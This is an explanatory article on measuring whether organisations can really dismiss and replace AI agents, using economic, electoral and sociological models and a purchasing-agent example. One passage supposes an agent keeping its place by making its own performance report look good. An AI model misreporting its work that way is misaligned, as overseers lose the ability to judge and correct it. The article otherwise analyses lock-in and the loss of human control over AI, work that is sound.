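# Replaceability of AI agents as a measurable test of human authority

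## What the test asks and the terms it uses

The replaceability of an AI agent is the degree to which the person or organisation it works for can dismiss it and get its work done some other way, at a tolerable cost and within a tolerable time. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for someone, such as placing orders or changing software. People usually describe their authority over such a system as a set of rights to instruct it, overrule it or switch it off. Replaceability is a way to check whether those rights have much effect in practice. It can be measured by whether a substitute can do the work, and by how many days and how much money the change takes. No established field studies the test under this name. Its parts come from organisational economics, accounting rules and recent writing on AI procurement, most of which was written for other purposes.

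Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy its parts. The agent reads the stock figures, picks suppliers, agrees prices and sends the orders. The contract lets the manufacturer cancel on one day's notice. But the two buyers who used to do the job have moved to other work, the supplier logins are in the agent's account, and nobody on the staff knows which supplier needs three weeks' warning before a holiday. If the manufacturer cancels on Monday, the production line will run short of parts by Friday. The managers and the company that sells the agent both know this, so when the agent starts to favour a more expensive supplier, the managers complain but keep paying.

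*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisational boundaries, notes that humans can gradually lose power by handing over judgment to agents, even when each handover looks reasonable and stays well controlled. The framework does not cover such effects because no single failure causes them.

### The layers of an agent

The manufacturer is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that claims authority over it. The provider is the company that sells the agent. It may supply the model, the runtime, or both. The model is the trained AI network that turns stock figures into a choice of supplier, and the runtime is the software around the model that plans and coordinates the work. The host is the principal's own system, which holds the permissions, the credentials and the record of what the agent did. Under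 *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposed contract between hosts and runtimes, the runtime proposes an action, and the host decides whether it may happen and records what is known about the result.

"Replace the agent" therefore has several meanings.

| What the manufacturer replaces | What changes | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The source of the choices and of most of the errors in them | The runtime, the contract, the logins, the order history |
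| The runtime | How the work proceeds, and any memory the old runtime kept | The host's permissions and records, and possibly the model |
| The host | The permissions, credentials and records themselves | Possibly both the model and the runtime |

One product can be both runtime and host, as it is in the manufacturer's case. Cancelling it is therefore very disruptive, because the manufacturer loses the logins and order history along with the agent.

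Majid illustrates the host's role with a purchasing handover. A manager approves an order, but the runtime then changes the delivery address, so the order needs a new approval. The host then sends it, but the connection fails before any reply arrives. The organisation switches to a second runtime, which proposes the same purchase under a new identifier. If there were no record of the first attempt, the factory could receive everything twice. To prevent this, the host holds the second order until a query to the purchasing system finds the first. Majid specifies and argues for this design but reports no implementation or measurements, so it can guide what a handover must carry but doesn't show how often real handovers go wrong.

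Buyers may not know which layer they are changing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine explicitly let users choose among models from different providers. HubSpot's Breeze agents supported only OpenAI models, so a firm that switched from Breeze to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent would have had a new contract and a new runtime but a model from the same developer.

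A provider can also change the model without any action by the principal. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper about armed forces that buy commercial models, lists "version drift" among the ways a supplier shapes its customer's decisions. An update alters what the model will do, and a customer without the right to keep the old version has to accept the change.

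### Formal and real authority

The distinction that the manufacturer's case turns on is nearly thirty years old. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a principal hires a subordinate to look for a project, and each of them may or may not learn what the possible projects are worth. A principal who learns picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate learns, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blind could land her with something worse. Her expected payoff is

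*u* = *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *E* is the probability that she becomes informed, *e* the probability that the subordinate does, *B* her profit from her favourite project, *α* the share of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) the cost of her effort. The subordinate holds real authority with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. To put illustrative numbers on the purchasing case: if the staff know enough to judge one order in ten, and the agent finds a workable supplier for 95% of orders, the agent in effect settles 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of them. The managers keep the formal right to overrule every one.

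The cause in this model is information. Replaceability is a second cause, and applying the model to it goes beyond the original. An uninformed principal in the model accepts any proposal for which *α* is above zero, since her only alternative is no project. In the basic model, candidates compete before the hire, but the principal cannot replace the agent afterwards. If she could, she would need to keep the incumbent only while its proposals were worth more to her than a substitute's, net of the cost of switching. A usable substitute therefore limits how far the incumbent's choices can depart from her interests, even when she cannot judge each one.

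In the reverse case, a manager may know which supplier she wants but be able to place the order only through the agent. This causes no problem while the agent carries out her instruction. Her authority comes into doubt when the agent does not carry it out, or when the provider changes its terms, and she has no other way to order.

*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) also tries to measure real authority over AI inside firms. It borrows the same distinction and proposes indicators such as whether front-line workers can act on an AI recommendation themselves, whether the output goes to them or to a supervisor, and whether the firm has a procedure for disagreements between people and the AI. Those indicators describe who decides while the AI stays in place, so a firm could score well on them even if it could not survive a week without the AI. Wei and Shu similarly argue that a "human in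 the loop" may approve every action and still lack control if an outside supplier has fixed the options.

### The four questions

*May the principal dismiss the agent?* The answer depends partly on the written terms, which state who may cancel, on what notice, and whether only for cause. It also depends on the measured time from the order to stop until the agent can start no further action. The existence of a stop button doesn't establish either. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop mechanism for 20 of their 30 agents and none for four that ran autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Majid distinguishes between halting new work, revoking authority, cancelling work in progress and replacing the runtime, each of which leaves different work unfinished.

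Whether anything else can do an agent's work is measured by the share of real tasks that a named substitute completes to a standard set beforehand, at the usual volume and with only the records it would actually inherit. A list of rival vendors is not enough, and neither is technical compatibility. Twenty of the 30 indexed agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, but a replacement that can reach the ordering system may still read an old approval too broadly or repeat an order after a timeout. The substitute need not match the incumbent's level of service. Wei and Shu count a system as replaceable if it can run in a reduced fallback mode without losing human authority, its policies or its audit trail. For any military system, they would ask whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes policy, withdraws or fails certification.

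*What does the change cost, and how long does it take?* Switching cost is everything the principal loses by changing agents, including money, time, errors, retraining and lost records. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, an analysis of software production with AI agents, Schieferdecker (2026) traces it to proprietary interfaces, data kept in a provider's own structures, work processes and skills fitted to one product, and the tools bought to go with it. The test needs the total switching cost from an actual change or a realistic trial, and the number of days until the substitute reaches the agreed standard. The days need separate reporting because a six-week change is no use to a factory with four days of stock, however little it costs. The tolerance threshold is the amount of harm or bad service a principal will bear before replacing the agent is worth the switching cost.

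To test whether a substitute would behave differently, the manufacturer can run it on past orders that the incumbent got wrong. If the incumbent overpaid on 50 orders and the substitute overpays on 30 of those, the shared-fault fraction, the part of the agent's fault that its replacement would also have, is 0.6. The manufacturer needs to count the substitute's new faults separately, using orders the incumbent got right. If the shared-fault fraction is high across all available agents, a condition known as capability monoculture, changing agents won't solve the problem.

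Averaging the four answers into a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer can make the other three useless. Switching quickly and cheaply to an agent with the same fault does not fix the fault, and a perfect substitute does not help a principal whose contract forbids leaving.

### Three exits

The answers also depend on whether the principal would switch to another model, to another provider, or back to people. A firm may be able to make one of these switches but not the others.

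Changing the model is often the least disruptive option, and sometimes takes only a menu setting. It may correct a fault in the model's judgment, but it doesn't change the provider's prices, terms or control over the records. Changing the provider addresses those, though the new provider may use a closely related model that makes much the same errors, as with the firm leaving Breeze. A complaint about the agent's choice of suppliers and a complaint about price rises therefore require different changes, and a principal that tests only one learns little about the other.

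Fallback to people, meaning that humans do the work without an AI agent, avoids both a provider's terms and any fault that all the models share. It requires staff who still know the job, enough of them to handle the volume, and access to the systems, all of which are lost over time unless someone maintains them. If the manufacturer found three vendors able to take over within a week but had no employee who could place the orders, it would have authority over which agent it uses but little over whether it uses one.

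For a single firm, that may be an acceptable bargain. Firms depend on many things they could not make themselves, and Schieferdecker defines sovereignty in this area as the ability to choose among alternatives and switch where necessary, which does not require complete independence. The risk is greater when everyone has made the same bargain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risks, describes an outcome in which people keep formal authority but lose effective influence, with no realistic means of ever regaining it. It treats ordinary delegation as harmless so long as people can still revise the arrangement. On that view, the exit to people matters most because it keeps delegation reversible, even for a principal that never expects to prefer people to agents.

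### Nominal and credible exit

A nominal exit is a right to dismiss an agent that the principal could not realistically use, such as the manufacturer's one-day cancellation clause. A credible exit is a right to dismiss that the principal could use and that others expect it to use when there is cause.

Accountants have used half of this distinction for years. The IFRS Foundation's standard IFRS 10 sets out when a company controls another entity and must include it in its accounts. For example, whether a fund manager controls the fund or merely acts for its investors can depend on whether the investors can remove the manager. The standard considers only "substantive" rights, which the holder has the practical ability to exercise. The barriers it lists closely resemble those in the purchasing case. They include financial penalties, terms that limit when the right can be exercised, missing information,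 and the absence of other managers willing or able to provide the service.

Two of the standard's examples show how removal rights can affect whether a manager is judged to control a fund. Both involve a manager with wide discretion and a 20% stake in the fund. If investors can remove the manager only for breach of contract, this stake might be enough to conclude that the manager controls the fund. The manager counts as the investors' agent if an independent board reappoints the manager every year and other managers in the industry could do the work. The IFRS Foundation wrote these rules for financial statements, and they don't address AI. They do show that a profession with money at stake can assess whether a right of removal is real and reach an auditable answer, although this still requires judgment.

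The accounting rule does not cover credibility. In another of its examples, an investor with the right to appoint and remove managers must disregard how likely it is to use that right. For authority over an AI agent, the likelihood matters because the provider's conduct depends on it. A provider that expects its customer to stay regardless has less reason to fix a fault or hold down a price. Expectations are harder to measure than costs, but reasonable evidence would include past dismissals, a standby contract with a second provider, and a trial change that the incumbent knows about.

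The phrase "credible exit" was used earlier in writing about online platforms. Squishy Computer's *Credible exit*, a 2022 newsletter essay, uses it to mean a user's ability to leave a service with what matters most. Domain names are the model case, because a site's owner can change hosting companies and keep the address. The essay expresses doubts about the right to export data, because an export is out of date once the user does anything more on the service, and it often comes in a format that makes no sense elsewhere. GitHub, a site for sharing software, lets people take a copy of their code but not the discussions of problems attached to it. The same difficulty arises with the purchasing agent, since a spreadsheet of past orders is easy to hand over, but the reasons for avoiding a certain supplier may exist only in the old runtime's memory.

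### What the test does not claim

Depending on something does not by itself mean losing authority to it. A hospital cannot do without electricity, but the power company does not run the hospital. Similarly, under IFRS 10, a supplier's economic dependence on its main customer does not by itself give the customer power over the supplier. Replaceability bears on authority only where the thing depended on also decides matters that the principal might want decided differently. The lack of a substitute therefore matters more when an agent has more discretion. If an agent follows a fixed rule, a low replaceability score indicates a problem of continuity and hardly one of authority.

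A credible exit also does not ensure that the principal will notice when it has cause to leave. That depends on information, the starting point of Aghion and Tirole's analysis. A manufacturer with three good substitutes for its agent may still keep a bad one for years if it has no idea what parts should cost. The test measures one condition of authority, and a principal that meets it can still fail to govern its agent.

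The test also does not measure whether the principal deserves to be obeyed. A firm that can replace its agent overnight can just as easily replace one that refused to falsify an invoice. Wei and Shu wrote after the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over limits on military use, and they asked who controlled the decision, setting aside which side was right. The answers to the four questions would likewise be the same for a lawful order and an unlawful one.

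## Economic and political models of the power to dismiss

Economists have long disagreed about whether the power to fire someone is a form of authority. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that an employer has any special power of command. They argued that an employer who tells a typist which letter to type is in the same position as a shopper who tells a grocer which tin to pack. If the typist or grocer refuses, the employer or shopper can only take the business elsewhere. On this view, a manufacturer's right to cancel its AI purchasing agent is an ordinary customer's right, and its value depends on how good the alternatives are.

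Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, argued that firing an employee differs from leaving a supplier because the employer keeps the assets the employee worked with. A shopper who gives up on a grocer also loses the use of the grocer's shelves, stock and delivery van, while an employer who fires a typist keeps the typewriter and the files. Hart and Moore treat a firm as the set of assets it owns, and ownership as the right to exclude other people from using an asset. An owner can therefore dismiss one worker and carry on with the rest, whereas a customer can only dismiss the entire supplier, including its staff and equipment. Hart and Moore credit Alchian and Demsetz with the observation that a boss can shut workers out of the firm's assets. Their own contribution was to work out how this affects behaviour. Workers who will need an asset next year have a reason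 to serve whoever will control access to it.

Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one rich customer. The chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100, which would make his meals worth 240 to the customer and nothing to anyone else. Other skippers are easy to find. But if the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree before he can earn anything from the new skill. An even three-way split would give him 80, less than his cost, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the customer can replace the skipper, so only the chef and the customer have to agree. The chef can then expect 120, and he learns the cuisine.

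A yacht's skipper is replaceable when the customer owns the yacht and indispensable when he owns it himself, even though his skills are the same. This fits the sociologist Richard Emerson's view that one party's power over another rests on the other's dependence. An AI agent that handles a manufacturer's purchasing can be in either position. Even if several other models could do the purchasing equally well, when the provider's account holds everything the work requires, the manufacturer can dismiss the agent only by taking its business elsewhere and leaving all of that behind.

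### Who keeps the agent's memory and logins

Hart and Moore's account of people and machines also applies to an agent's credentials, records, prompts and memory. Credentials come closest to their idea of ownership, since whoever controls a login can keep others out. If the supplier accounts are in the manufacturer's name, it can shut out the old agent and let in a new one the next day. If they are in the provider's name, the manufacturer first has to ask every supplier for a new account. Records of orders and approvals are easy to copy, and under Majid's contract they stay with the host.

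Prompts, the written instructions that tell the agent how the firm wants its buying done, are plain text, but staff may have spent months adjusting them to suit one model, and another model may respond differently to the same words. Memory is often the hardest of the four to move, because the runtime may store it in a form that no other runtime can read.

Hart and Moore show that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner. Their examples include a lock and its key, and a list of clients' names and the list of their addresses. The manufacturer's order history and the agent's memory of the reasons behind it are a similar pair, so a provider that hands over only the history gives a successor much less than half of what it needs.

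Hart and Moore also find that if an asset is useless to everyone else without a particular person, that person should own it. Notes on one manufacturer's stock levels and holiday deadlines are of little use without that manufacturer, so it should hold them. But the same rule can favour the provider. If only the provider's runtime can read the memory containing those notes, the provider is indispensable too, and the argument for the manufacturer's ownership disappears. This is because Hart and Moore ask which ownership gives people the best incentive to invest, not who ought to be in charge. A principal that wants to be able to leave should insist on a memory format that other runtimes can read, since owning an unreadable file does it little good.

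Ownership of an agent's memory also affects how much work the manufacturer puts into the agent. Suppose writing down the firm's buying rules would cost 100 in staff time and be worth 180. If the rules end up in the provider's account, the provider can bargain over access to them when the contract is renewed. An even split would leave the manufacturer with 90, less than it spent. If the rules stay on the manufacturer's own system and the provider is replaceable, the manufacturer can keep the full 180. A firm that does not control its agent's memory therefore has a reason not to record the knowledge that a replacement would need.

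In Hart and Moore's model, bargaining is free and always ends in agreement, so ownership changes how people share the gains, but a dispute never stops the work. A real provider could withhold the logins for three weeks while the lawyers argue. Holmström (1999) argued in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that the model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. This matters because many principals are firms. A manufacturer that holds the credentials still has to decide which employee can use them, and that employee may have left by the time it needs to dismiss the agent.

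### How much harm makes leaving worthwhile

Hart and Moore's account helps to explain what a principal loses by leaving, but not how badly an agent must behave before leaving is worth it. The tolerance threshold calculated below is not taken from any of the works discussed here, and its figures are hypothetical.

Suppose that the incumbent agent does harm worth *x* a month, for example by overpaying for parts, and that the manufacturer plans *H* months ahead. If it keeps the agent, it loses *xH*. If it replaces the agent, it pays a one-off cost *F* for new contracts, integration and retraining. It also bears a shortfall of *g* a month during a transition of *T* months. Finally, it loses *d* a month if the substitute is dearer or worse than the incumbent in other respects. Replacing the agent pays when *xH* exceeds *F* + *gT* + *dH*, or

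*x* > (*F* + *gT*)/*H* + *d*

Suppose *F* is 600,000, *g* is 100,000, *T* is six months, *H* is 24 months and *d* is 20,000. The one-off and transition costs total 1.2 million, or 50,000 a month over two years. Adding *d*, the lasting gap in quality, gives a threshold of 70,000 a month. The manufacturer would therefore do better to accept overpayments of 69,000 a month, about 1.66 million over the two years, even though its contract lets it cancel in a day.

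That threshold assumes that the substitute does not have the incumbent's fault. If the shared-fault fraction is *σ*, replacing the agent removes only (1 − *σ*)*x* of the harm, so the threshold must be divided by 1 − *σ*. A threshold of 70,000 a month rises to 175,000 when *σ* is 0.6 and to 700,000 when it is 0.9. When *σ* is 1, no amount of harm would make replacement worthwhile.

| Case | Threshold if the substitute lacks the fault | Threshold if it shares 60% of the fault |
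|---|---|---|
| As above | 70,000 | 175,000 |
| Transition takes three months | 57,500 | 143,750 |
| Manufacturer plans only 12 months ahead | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| Old agent keeps working, and doing harm, until the transition ends | 86,667 | 216,667 |

The shared-fault fraction depends on the complaint. It is zero for a fee rise that rivals have not matched, but it might be 0.6 for a poor choice of suppliers. The manufacturer would then tolerate two and a half times as much harm from bad judgement as from high fees.

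Choosing a better substitute can matter more than speeding up the handover. Halving the transition lowers the threshold from 175,000 to 143,750, while finding a substitute that shares only 30% of the fault lowers it to 100,000. Such a substitute may not exist, and researchers have approached the question by measuring how similar different models' errors are. Replacement by people may also be a stronger threat than replacement by another agent, even if people cost more. If human buyers shared none of the model's fault but cost 60,000 a month more than the agent, counting their own mistakes, the threshold for going back to them would be 110,000, with the same one-off and transition costs.

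The formula treats the harm as steady, so a small chance of a disaster has to be included as an average loss. It also counts harm to other people only if the principal does, so a firm whose agent cheats its suppliers may have no financial reason to replace the agent. The manufacturer also has to know *x*, which may take some effort to find out.

### Why a locked-in principal stops checking

A principal that cannot easily leave has less reason to make that effort. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this with a vendor (the provider), a deployer (the principal), and a regulator that follows fixed rules. The provider first chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much effort, *e*, to put into reducing harm. The principal sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the system, and then chooses how closely to monitor it, *m*. The principal cannot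 adopt a system that is less open than procurement rules require.

Harm then occurs with probability *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the risk before the provider does anything about it. Evidence of the harm is more likely to emerge if the system is more open or the principal monitors it more. The regulator penalises the provider only when there is evidence. The principal also needs evidence to recover any of its loss, and switching costs limit how much it can recover. Without them the recoverable fraction is *δ*. With a switching cost of *s*, its effective recourse is

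*δ*/(1 + *s*)

A switching cost of 1 therefore halves the principal's recourse, and a cost of 9 cuts it to a tenth.

Evidence is worth less to a principal with less recourse, and monitoring costs money, so the principal monitors less. Evidence then emerges less often, which lowers the provider's expected penalty, and the provider puts less effort into reducing harm. The provider also never makes its system more open than the rules require, because openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance": the provider meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society. Paperwork is a poor guide to how well a provider behaves, because in the model the provider's openness stays at the minimum while harm rises with lock-in.

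In their worked example, the initial risk is 0.6, the minimum openness is 0.2, and the other cost and sensitivity parameters equal 1. Monitoring and harm reduction then satisfy two equations:

*m* = (0.6 − *e*) · exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *s*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *m*) + *Δ*

Here *Δ* is the provider's exposure to independent audit, which does not depend on its cooperation or on the principal's monitoring. If the second equation gives a value above 0.6, the provider stops at 0.6 because no harm remains at that level.

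| Switching cost *s* | Independent audit *Δ* | Monitoring *m* | Harm reduction *e* | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Lowering the switching cost, *s*, from 9 to 1 more than triples the monitoring and reduces expected harm by about 27%. But setting *s* to zero in the same equations, a case that Burnat and Davidson do not report, still leaves a chance of harm of about 0.21. Even a principal that can switch for free has to pay for monitoring, and the provider still decides how much the principal can observe.

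In the third row, independent audit removes all the harm, and the principal stops monitoring because there is none left to find. Burnat and Davidson prove that for any switching cost, some finite amount of independent audit brings harm reduction up to the socially best level. In the example, about 0.42 is enough whether *s* is 1 or 9, so the result in the third row does not depend on its lower switching cost. A principal that could never leave its provider might therefore still get a safe system, provided that auditors can obtain evidence without the provider's permission and a regulator acts on it.

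The theorem is less reassuring about actual audits. *Δ* measures only exposure that the provider cannot obstruct, so the theorem assumes away much of what goes wrong in practice. Burnat and Davidson accept that a captured or ceremonial audit adds little to *Δ*. Their model has one provider and no repeated dealings, and they did not fit its parameters to data. It also treats leaving and compensation together as recourse, so it cannot separate the value of being able to leave from the value of a good damages clause.

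Audit is also narrower than authority, because a regulator penalises only harms that the law recognises. If the manufacturer wants its agent to prefer local suppliers and the agent keeps choosing distant ones, an auditor may find nothing wrong. In the model, the provider also stays in the market only if the sale is worth more than its costs and expected penalties. If strict audits drove it out, a locked-in principal would need a substitute after all.

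Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) had earlier described how a dissatisfied customer's two options, leaving (exit) and complaining (voice), affect each other. He argued that complaints are more effective when the customer could leave. But he also thought that easy exit could weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality and would complain most effectively are often the first to go. Burnat and Davidson's model captures something like the first effect, since monitoring is worth more when the principal has recourse. It cannot capture the second, because it has only one principal. If many firms use the same purchasing agent, those with expert buyers may be the first to notice the overpayments and leave, so the provider would keep the customers least able to tell it what is wrong.

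### Punishing and selecting in elections

Political scientists have studied the electorate as a principal whose main power is dismissal. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, calls one person accountable to another if the first is understood to have a duty to act on the second's behalf and the second can reward or punish them for how well they do it. Voters might use elections to control politicians by punishing bad performance or by selecting better politicians, and these two aims can conflict.

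*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models elections only as a way to punish officeholders. An officeholder learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. Voters see the result but not the effort or the conditions, so they cannot tell laziness from bad luck. They re-elect the officeholder if the result meets a standard they have set. If the standard is too high, the officeholder gives up and enjoys the office while it lasts, and if it is too low, the officeholder does only what re-election requires. All candidates have the same abilities and preferences, so voters ignore what challengers promise. Challengers matter only because they are available as replacements, which requires that someone want the office.

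Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on Ferejohn's article of the same title, explain why the officeholder has to take the threat of dismissal seriously. Voters cannot undo a bad result once they see it, and the replacement will be exactly as good as the incumbent, so they lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Because the two are equally good, dismissal cannot get voters a better officeholder and can only make officeholders work harder.

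The punishment works because voters are indifferent between the candidates. Fearon argues that even small differences between them can stop it from working. Voters who care about the future will keep an incumbent who seems slightly better than the challenger, even after a bad term, and replace one who seems slightly worse, even after a good term. The officeholder's work then affects the vote only if it changes voters' opinion of what kind of politician they have, so voters cannot credibly threaten to punish bad work itself.

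Actual voters may not reason this way. In a laboratory experiment, Woon (2012), in *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting*, found that participants tended strongly to vote on past performance, although theory predicted that they would concentrate on selecting the better politician. This tendency makes punishment more believable than the theory implies. A purchasing department may not behave the same way, since its rules may require it to compare future costs and ignore past grievances.

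The tolerance threshold has the weakness that Fearon describes, because it counts only future harm. A provider that overcharged for a year and then convincingly promised to stop would face no penalty, however much it had already taken. Switching costs worsen the problem by making the principal prefer the incumbent even when the substitute is identical. To deter such a provider, the manufacturer would sometimes have to leave even when staying would be the better choice in that one decision, because leaving affects how its next provider behaves.

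Selection and punishment conflict less when the good candidates are those who always do the work. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies this case, with voters who can replace an incumbent by drawing a new politician from a pool. Some politicians always make an effort, and others do so only if it helps them stay in office. When effort requires little sacrifice, voters can judge it accurately and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, in which even the opportunists always work. Under the same conditions, there are also bad equilibria in which slacking keeps recurring and incumbents with good reputations are sometimes dismissed because voters expect them to slack. The long-run outcome is more certain when the incentives are too weak to keep opportunists working all the time, because voters eventually dismiss every opportunist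 who takes office and settle permanently on a politician who always works.

This reassuring result holds only if voters lose little by replacing a politician and each new politician is an independent draw from the pool. If one politician in ten is good, the loss from a change must be less than a tenth of what one period of effort is worth to voters. Both conditions are doubtful for AI agents. Switching can cost more than a month's work is worth, and if the available models have similar faults, a principal that has rejected one already knows a good deal about the next.

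A principal may dismiss agents less often than it used to without having lost control of them. Gieczewski and Li showed that voters do better to become more lenient over time, correcting an error in Ferejohn's derivation of the result that voters should keep the same standard in every period. The prospect of easier re-election later makes the office more valuable, so officeholders work harder early on to keep it. In a simple version of the model, the chance of re-election rises from 50% in the first period to about 68% in the long run.

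### Whether the threat reaches an AI agent

In the election models, the officeholder who decides how hard to work is also the one who loses the job. With an AI agent, the model makes the purchasing decisions, but the provider loses the revenue if the manufacturer cancels. The model may have nothing to lose, since it can go on serving other customers and none of these theories gives a reason to think that losing one matters to it. The manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the threat of cancellation to make the model more careful with tomorrow's orders, but the threat can give the provider a reason to retrain the model, correct the software around it or lower the price.

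Even if a model acted to keep its place, the threat of dismissal might not improve its work. Ferejohn's officeholder can stay in office only by producing good results, because voters see the results for themselves. But a purchasing agent may also write the monthly report the managers use to judge it. It could keep its place by making the report look good, so the managers would need a separate source of information about prices.

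The provider would lose revenue if the manufacturer left, but perhaps not enough to make it correct the fault. Suppose the manufacturer pays 30,000 a month and correcting the fault would cost 5 million. If the manufacturer leaves, the provider loses 720,000 in revenue over two years, so letting the customer go would be cheaper. The repair would be worth its cost only if at least seven such customers would otherwise leave. Ferejohn found a related problem among voters with different interests. If each group judges the incumbent by what it receives itself, the incumbent can exploit the divisions between them. Voters keep control only if they judge by a common measure of performance. Customers of an AI provider might similarly agree on one published error rate and threaten to leave if it rises.

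Dismissal is also a weaker threat if the dismissed party expects to return. Ferejohn concluded that voters do worse when ousted politicians are more likely to return to office, and Gieczewski and Li confirm this under some assumptions. A market with two or three capable providers could have the same effect. A provider that a manufacturer drops after a bad year knows that the manufacturer may have to come back if the next provider also performs badly.

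Having very similar agents available helps with some faults but not others. If a provider could correct the problem with more effort, as with slow repairs or high fees, close substitutes help because the manufacturer gives up little by leaving. If the problem lies in the model's judgement and no provider knows how to correct it, punishing the provider achieves nothing. The manufacturer then has to find an agent that judges differently or give the decision back to its buyers.

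## Studies of workers who were hard to replace

Sociologists have long studied employees whom managers had formal authority over but could not easily do without. Economic and political models of dismissal are built on assumptions, but much of this research is based on real workplaces. It bears on whether being hard to replace gives anyone power over the people formally in charge.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined dependence in a way that later researchers built on. One party, A, depends more on another, B, the more A wants what B can help provide, and less the more available it is elsewhere. B's power over A equals that dependence. The difficulty of getting the alternatives also matters, so an employee depends less on an employer if other jobs are within easy reach. Emerson left the exact formula to later research, so the definition shows what raises or lowers dependence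 but not by how much.

Emerson thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom. Dependence is also mutual. The manufacturer needs its agent's provider to keep the production line supplied, and the provider needs the manufacturer's fees. If those fees are a tiny part of the provider's income, the provider has the advantage. If they are most of it, each has a lot of power over the other, and on Emerson's account one firm's power does not cancel out the other's. Gulati and Sytch (2007) likewise distinguish how much two firms depend on each other in total from how unequal that dependence is.

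Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other, so power can exist without being used, and it becomes visible only when someone makes an unwelcome demand. A purchasing department that has never had a dispute with its provider therefore can't assume that it is in charge. This is a reason to measure replaceability directly, before any dispute.

An absence of complaints may even be a symptom of dependence. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for a process in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Managers who cannot leave a provider might come to believe that the expensive supplier their agent prefers is worth the price. They would stop complaining but remain just as dependent.

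The weaker party can change the dependence itself in four ways. It can want less of what the other provides, so the manufacturer could give its agent fewer orders to place. It can find another source, such as a second agent kept ready. It can try to make the stronger party value the relationship more, which the manufacturer could do by becoming a customer the provider would hate to lose. Or it can join with others to cut off the stronger party's alternatives, for example by bargaining jointly with other customers. A test of replaceability detects the second of these and would miss much of the last two.

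Mechanic (1962) applied similar ideas to people near the bottom of organisations, such as secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates, who can have considerable influence without any authority. Mechanic hypothesised that, other things being equal, a person who is hard to replace has more power than one who is easy to replace. Even here, being hard to replace was only one factor, and others included effort, interest and a willingness to use power.

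### The maintenance men in the French factories

In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, Crozier (1964) studied three factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, none with more than about 400 employees. Each director held nearly all the formal authority in the factory but could do little with it. Directors could not hire, dismiss or promote workers. Detailed seniority rules determined who worked at which machine, and two strong unions watched for any departure from them.

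Almost everything in these factories was predictable except the machines, which often broke down. A serious breakdown stopped production and forced managers to reassign operators under the seniority rules, which caused a good deal of friction. Only the maintenance men and the technical engineer knew how to repair the machines. Crozier described the maintenance men's power in the workshops as considerable, but hidden and illegitimate.

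The maintenance workers took care to stay hard to replace. In a 1996 thesis on power between departments, O'Byrne reports from Crozier's book that they worked by rule of thumb, kept their skills within their own group and destroyed any written documentation on maintenance. O'Byrne adds that preventive maintenance would have greatly reduced their control by turning unpredictable repairs into routine work. AcaWiki's summary of the book, *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, gives the general argument that where impersonal rules decide nearly everything, whoever controls the few remaining uncertainties gains power out of proportion to their rank.

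Opinion surveys could easily have missed this. When Crozier asked staff which job was most important to the running of the factory, only 2% of production workers and none of the foremen named the maintenance men, while 29% of production workers named the director. Importance and power are different, but the answers suggest that a firm should not rely on asking its staff which AI agent it could least do without.

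An AI agent can become hard to replace in the same way, without anyone intending it, when only its own runtime can read what it has learned about the firm's suppliers. To avoid this, the manufacturer needs its own record of that knowledge, equivalent to a repair manual, and should check that someone else can follow it.

Written records may not be enough, however. *Theorising organisational power and politics* (Clark, 1978) discusses Fred Goldner's study of an American company's industrial relations unit, which negotiated with unions and handled workers' grievances. The union agreement was written down, but the unit's staff repeatedly tried to convince other managers not to take its clauses literally. The unit's power came from interpreting the agreement, and other departments could not directly assess how well it did so. A purchasing agent's successor could face the same problem if it inherited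 every past approval but could not tell which ones were exceptions.

### Testing the idea across departments

Crozier's factories were a single, unusual case. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that a footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book led a team of five at the University of Alberta to develop the idea into a testable theory. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) proposed that a department's power depends on a combination of how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to substitute and how central it is. They defined substitutability as the organisation's ability to get the department's work done some other way.

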